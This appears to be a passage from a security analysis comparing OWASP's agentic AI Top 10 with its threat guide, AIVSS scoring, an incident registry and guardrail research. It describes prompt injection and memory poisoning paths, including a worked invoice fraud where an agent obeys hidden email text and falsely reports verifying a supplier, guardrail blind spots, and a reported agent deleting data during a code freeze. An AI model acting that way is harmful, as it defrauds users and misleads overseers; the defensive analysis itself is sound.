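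The timing fits the idea that incidents guided the choice of categories. The first version of the threat guide came out in February 2025, and *The Agent Incident Registry* dates the disclosure of EchoLeak to June and the Replit deletion to July. Selection by incidents also explains why the list gained a supply chain category and why ASI10 covers a single agent that goes wrong on its own. But it can't explain why Agent Communication Poisoning (T12) grew into a wider category with no named case while Resource Overload (T4) lost its entry. The launch post also uses the word "incident" loosely. The registry codes EchoLeak as a demonstrated attack because nobody documented harm to a customer, and the planted prompt in Amazon Q failed to run as intended.

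A rule against repeating the LLM list explains why T4, which has a close counterpart in LLM10:2025, has no entry of its own in the agentic list. It also helps explain why ASI08 covers only faults that spread, since LLM09:2025 already covers false statements in general. But the rule fits the threat guide better than the agentic list, which covers both the supply chain and RAG even though the guide left them to the LLM list. The rule also doesn't explain why T8 has no entry of its own, because the LLM list has no entry for poor records.

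OWASP may have left out controls that apply to nearly every threat, and T8 would be the clearest example. The threat guide's summary table recommends monitoring, logging or auditing for at least fourteen of the seventeen threats, including T8, but authentication or identity checks for about six. That difference may be why missing authentication could support a category (ASI07) and missing logs could not. This would explain no other outcome, because T4 and T14 do not describe missing controls of this kind.

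Grouping threats by who applies the fix explains the consolidation best. OWASP merged privilege compromise (T3) with identity spoofing (T9), and the people who manage accounts and keys can deal with both. Code execution (T11) could stay separate from ordinary tool misuse because engineers who build sandboxes handle it. Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems (T14) had no single fix and so no single owner. The explanation is weaker for resource overload (T4) and repudiation (T8), which have no entries of their own even though a platform team can set quotas and a security operations team can keep logs. It also fits ASI08 poorly, because stopping a cascade may take several teams.

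The table asks whether each rule explains each outcome.

| Outcome | Incidents | Avoiding the LLM list | Leaving out shared controls | Who applies the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain added as ASI04 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| T3 and T9 merged in ASI03 | No | No | No | Yes |
| T10 and T15 merged in ASI09 | No | No | No | Partly |
| T7 and T13 merged in ASI10 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| T5 widened into ASI08 | No | Partly | No | No |
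| T11 kept apart from T2 | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| T12 widened into ASI07 | No | No | No | Yes |
| T4 without a category | No | Yes | No | No |
| T8 without a category | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| T14 without a category | No | No | No | Yes |

OWASP seems to have grouped most threats by the kind of repair they need, left T4 to the LLM list, and turned T8 into general advice. ASI08 is hard to explain except as a danger that people who build connected agents take seriously. None of this is strong evidence of intent, because four rules chosen afterwards can explain almost any set of ten outcomes, and OWASP has not said that it grouped threats by who fixes them.

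### What OWASP's scoring system keeps

AIVSS is another possible origin of the list. It has its own ten core risks, which OWASP describes in version 0.8 of the AIVSS document as the categories "on which the Top 10 is largely based". An appendix gives each agentic category one primary AIVSS risk and two secondary ones. The table reverses that mapping, going from AIVSS risks to agentic categories.

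| AIVSS core risk | Primary for | Secondary for |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Tool Misuse | ASI02, ASI05 | ASI04 |
| Agent Access Control Violation | ASI03, ASI10 | ASI05, ASI07, ASI09 |
| Agent Cascading Failures | ASI08 | ASI06 |
| Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | ASI07 | ASI02, ASI04, ASI08 |
| Agent Identity Impersonation | ASI09 | ASI03, ASI07 |
| Agent Memory and Context Manipulation | ASI06 | ASI01, ASI08 |
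| Insecure Agent Critical Systems Interaction | None | ASI01, ASI02, ASI05 |
| Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Risk | ASI04 | None |
| Agent Untraceability | None | ASI03, ASI10 |
| Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | ASI01 | ASI06, ASI09, ASI10 |

The claim that the Top 10 rests largely on AIVSS is partly convincing. An earlier edition of OWASP's AIVSS document has the same ten risks in the same order. If that edition predates the agentic list, as it appears to, OWASP's agent projects already had a supply chain risk when the threat guide still had none. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also name Michael Bargury, one of the agentic list's reviewers, as a co-leader of AIVSS.

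Three categories fit the threat guide better than AIVSS. ASI05 shares its primary AIVSS risk with ASI02, but the guide already had a separate threat for code execution, T11. ASI09 maps to identity impersonation in AIVSS, but the guide's T15 is a much closer match because an agent can mislead a reviewer without impersonating anyone. The third category is rogue agents, which OWASP treats in AIVSS as a condition that emerges from failures of access control, traceability and goal enforcement, but listed in the guide as a separate threat, T13. The agentic list probably drew on both documents.

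Two AIVSS risks have no category of their own: untraceability and agents acting on critical systems, such as production infrastructure or financial controls. The second omission is easier to defend, because critical systems are where harm happens rather than how. An agent could damage a power network through goal hijack, tool misuse or malicious code.

According to OWASP, the agentic categories emphasise attackers' techniques and failure modes, while AIVSS describes classes of weakness that a company can score. That would explain why untraceability stays in AIVSS, since an assessor can inspect and rate a system's logs before any attack.

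The scoring method also treats untraceability as something that worsens other weaknesses. An assessor starts with a score from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, and then adds an uplift for the agent:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Each factor is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. One of them, opacity, measures how little anyone can see or audit inside the agent. The threat multiplier depends on how mature the known exploits are. A final multiplier lowers the total if the company has good defences.

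Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 7, the factors add up to 6, the threat multiplier is 1 and the company has no useful defences. The uplift is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the AIVSS score is 8.8. If the company can see and audit everything the agent does, the opacity factor falls from 1 to 0, the factors add up to 5 and the score is 8.5. Poor visibility therefore adds 0.3 points to any type of flaw with these values. OWASP treats poor visibility elsewhere as both a risk and an amplifier, but the agentic list has no category for it and no score it could raise.

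Expert opinion doesn't explain the choice either. In December 2025, OWASP asked AIVSS contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. They put access control first, followed closely by critical systems and goal manipulation. Untraceability and cascading failures both ranked low, but only cascading failures has an agentic category. The survey probably didn't influence the list, which came out the same month. OWASP notes that the average scores differed by at most 31% of the available range, so the ranking is not very firm.

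### Separating where an attack enters from what it hits

Several boundary problems arise because one code has to describe an entry point, a damaged part and a result at once. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, argue that classifications built on a single dimension can hide the path of an attack. From a review of 66 studies, they developed a scheme that describes each threat in four ways:

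- the surface it affects, such as the agent's goal, reasoning, memory or tools;
- the boundary through which it enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and a person or between two agents;
- the security property it violates, such as confidentiality or the integrity of the agent's goal;
- the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it.

A malicious instruction in a tool's reply, for example, enters at the boundary between agent and tool, affects the agent's reasoning and may lead to an unauthorised action. An analyst using the agentic list has to decide whether that is ASI01, ASI02, ASI04 or a combination. The scheme avoids this choice because the analyst fills in each dimension separately.

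The dropped threats also fit more clearly among the security properties. Availability is one of these properties, and Baek and colleagues list a threat in which an attacker traps an agent in endless reasoning. This is the part of T4 that has no category in the agentic list. Another property is oversight and accountability, which an agent violates if nobody can attribute its actions.

The scheme still has no clear place for ASI08. Baek and colleagues discuss how threats persist and spread, but they don't record the order of events as a dimension. Two attacks could get the same labels even if one began in memory and ended in a tool call and the other ran the opposite way. The scheme is also too complex for a Top 10. It may need several labels per dimension, and it doesn't show developers which threat to deal with first.

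Their survey supports the view that some agentic categories rest on less evidence than others. In 22 studies that tested attacks and published code, data or other materials, the evidence was mostly about prompts and reasoning, memory, and tools, usually with a single agent. There was less evidence on threats between people and agents, complex groups of agents, and system-wide failures. These are the subjects of ASI09, ASI07 and ASI08, three of the four categories for which the launch post names no case. The researchers warn that the gaps apply to the studies they selected, not the whole field, but the match suggests that ASI08 and ASI09, like ASI07, were included partly in anticipation of future cases.

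### How the categories work on recorded incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* is the best available test of how the categories work in practice. Its curators gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and ended up with 487 records, which they froze on 5 September 2026. They placed 451 records within the scope of the agentic list. The other 36 are mostly failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI.

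The curators wrote a rule for each code, and a record gets the code only if its sources support the mechanism.

| Code | What the sources must show |
|---|---|
| ASI01 | An attacker's instructions or content redirected the agent's objective, decisions or course of action. |
| ASI02 | The agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but stayed within its privileges. |
| ASI03 | Someone or something abused delegation, credentials, authorisation, identity or inherited privileges. |
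| ASI04 | A component, its registry or an update was hostile, compromised or tampered with. |
| ASI05 | Code or a command ran by a route that should not have allowed it, or escaped a sandbox. |
| ASI06 | Corrupted stored or retrievable context affected later reasoning, planning or tool use. |
| ASI07 | Someone injected, forged, replayed, intercepted or altered a message on its way between agents. |
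| ASI08 | A fault spread beyond its origin to other agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. |
| ASI09 | A person relied too much on deceptive or incorrect output and took the consequential action. |
| ASI10 | An agent behaved harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope. |

Some of these rules settle questions that OWASP's shorter definitions leave open. A fault that spreads between sessions of one agent counts as ASI08. ASI09 applies even without an attacker, as when a reviewer approves an honest mistake. ASI05 includes commands as well as code, which makes it clearer how to treat shell tools.

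The 451 records in scope have 964 codes in total, an average of 2.14 each. Only 101 records have a single code. The other 350 (78%) have two or more, with an average of about 2.5.

The full coverage shows that an analyst can use the ten categories to index a large and varied collection, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete. The curators both decided which records were in scope and wrote the rules, and a rule as broad as the one for ASI10 will catch many cases that fit nowhere else.

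The overlap is harder to interpret because the average of 2.14 doesn't distinguish between two cases. An incident may have two codes because it had two stages, such as a poisoned memory followed by a harmful payment, in which case the second code adds information. It may also have two codes because both categories describe the same event, in which case the boundary between them has failed.

The Replit deletion probably belongs to the second kind. According to the registry, the agent reportedly acted during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. If its account allowed the deletion, the agent misused a tool within its privileges (ASI02), but it also behaved harmfully outside its authorised scope (ASI10). Both codes describe the same act, and the difference is whether "authorised" refers to the account's settings or the user's instructions.

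The boundary between ASI02 and ASI03 depends on the agent's permissions, but public reports often omit them, which weakens the boundary. In the registry, the tool access field is unknown for all 487 records, and the curators left tool privilege out of their analysis because too few sources covered it. An individual report may still include enough detail to choose between the two codes, and company investigators can usually look up the permissions.

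Many real failures also involve no attacker. The registry has 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, and 81 of them involved harm to a real party. In 34 of those 81 cases, or 42%, nobody had attacked the system. ASI01 and ASI07 can't apply to these cases because both require someone to interfere. That leaves mostly ASI02, ASI08, ASI09 and ASI10 for classifying them, so the unclear boundary between ASI02 and ASI10 affects more than a few unusual cases.

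The registry can't show how consistently people apply the codes. In 271 records, the curators kept at least one code from an earlier round of coding. Another 175 have codes that come only from rules, and 5 have special corrections. A second reviewer checked all the records but could see the existing labels, so the researchers reported no rate of agreement between coders. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

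The registry's chart of records per code does not rank risks, because publicity, vendors' disclosure habits and the activity of individual researchers affect which events reach the registry. One independent research site supplies more of the registry's sources than any other. A category with many records could be common, easy to demonstrate, or popular with people who publish.

### How much of each list a text filter can see

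A guardrail is a filter that checks text going into or coming out of a model. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that examines one user message or one agent response at a time. The paper includes a taxonomy of 185 kinds of attack and harmful response and compares it with OWASP's three documents.

| Document | Items covered | Items not covered |
|---|---|---|
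| LLM list, 2025 edition | 8 of 10 | LLM03, LLM09 |
| Threat guide, version 1.1 | 8 of 17 | T5, T7, T8, T10, T12, T13, T14, T16, T17 |
| Agentic list | 6 of 10 | ASI04, ASI07, ASI08, ASI10 |

The figures show how much of each document concerns risks that may be visible in a single piece of text, not how good the lists are. According to the researchers, the missing items involve several agents, architecture and governance, or the model's own limitations. For example, a filter can read a request to reveal a password, but it can't detect from one message that a company keeps no logs.

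The guardrail's taxonomy covers 47% of the guide but 60% of the agentic list, partly because OWASP merged threats into wider categories. For example, the taxonomy covers deceived reviewers (T15) but not overwhelmed ones (T10). The reconstructed table places both under ASI09, which the researchers count as covered, so the gap at T10 no longer lowers the share.

The comparison gives the reconstructed table some support. Of the eight threats the guardrail covers, seven map to the six categories it covers, and T4 maps to none. The uncovered threats map to uncovered categories, except for T10 and T14, and the table marks those two pairings as weak. This support is limited because the researchers may have worked from OWASP's own matrix.

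Risks labelled "covered" are also less fully covered than the label suggests. Li, Yi, Liao and colleagues count ASI01 as covered but say that the guardrail can't detect goals that an attacker changes gradually over several turns. All their models had F1 scores, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms, of at least 94% on the benchmarks they built for the purpose. On samples adapted from other groups' benchmarks, the largest model scored 91.29%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that testing on their own material may inflate the results.

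### Criticism of the list's scope

Cisco objects that OWASP's lists, like the other frameworks it reviewed, cover "only slices" of AI risk. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* rates OWASP on seven dimensions. OWASP gets a "Yes" for AI security, a "Partial" for lifecycle scope, for multi-agent systems and tools, and for supply chain, and a "No" for content safety, for images and other non-text data, and for combining everything in one framework.

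Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" on all seven. The ratings put OWASP's lists in one column, although the agentic list covers groups of agents much more fully than the LLM list. The rating for images is partly out of date because the 2026 LLM list includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video. Content safety means keeping a model from producing material such as hate speech, so leaving it out of a security list is reasonable. *SingGuard-NSFA* excludes it for the same reason.

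The comment on lifecycle scope is fairer. Agents pass through training, testing, release and retirement, but most of the ten definitions describe an agent that is already running, so the list has a gap for corrupted in-house training data.

### One false invoice under three lists

Suppose an attacker emails a company's invoice agent and uses hidden text to instruct it to remember a new bank account for a regular supplier. The account is really the attacker's. The agent saves the note. Two weeks later the attacker sends a false invoice for $18,000 in the supplier's name. The agent finds that the account on the invoice matches the one in its memory, prepares the payment and reports that it has verified the supplier. A reviewer approves the payment, and the agent sends the money.

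| Step | LLM list, 2025 edition | Threat guide | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys hidden text in the email. | LLM01 | T6 | ASI01 |
| It stores a false bank account. | LLM04, loosely | T1 | ASI06 |
| It uses its payment tool to pay a false invoice. | None clearly | T2 | ASI02 |
| The reviewer believes the agent's assurance. | LLM09 | T15 | ASI09 |

The threat guide and the agentic list describe the fraud equally well, each with four codes, so reducing fifteen threats to ten categories didn't make this incident simpler to record. A team using the guide would have found all four threats before launch by answering yes to its questions about reasoning, memory, tools and people.

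The LLM list fits this case less well. In the threat guide, OWASP says that poisoning an agent's live memory goes beyond the static data that LLM04:2025 covers. LLM06:2025 (Excessive Agency) is a poor fit for the payment, because an invoice agent needs the power to pay invoices and this one already had to ask for approval.

ASI01 is the least certain of the agentic codes. After reading the email, the agent was still trying to pay genuine suppliers, so a strict reader could say that its goal never changed. But the registry's rule covers content that redirects an agent's decisions or course of action, so the code applies.

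ASI09 depends on who took the consequential action. The agent sent the money, but it needed the reviewer's approval to do so. If the company instead let the agent pay first and had the reviewer check payments at the end of the month, the approval would no longer cause the loss, and ASI09 would no longer fit on a strict reading. The registry's curators face the same difficulty in a separate field, where they choose between an agent that acted and a person who acted on its output. They marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable on that point.

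If the company records only one code, the owner of the memory store would probably choose ASI06, and the finance department might choose ASI09. Baek and colleagues' scheme would avoid that choice by listing memory and tools as the affected surfaces and recording where the email and the reviewer each interacted with the agent. The scheme would not record that the email came two weeks before the invoice, which investigators would need to know to find the false entry.

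A guardrail can cover a category and still miss attacks in it. *SingGuard-NSFA* covers all four agentic codes in the table, but its response filter looks for dangerous commands, malicious code, attack procedures and leaked credentials. A polite note that a supplier has passed verification contains none of these. The filter for incoming messages might catch the hidden instruction, but only if the company also runs it on emails the agent fetches.
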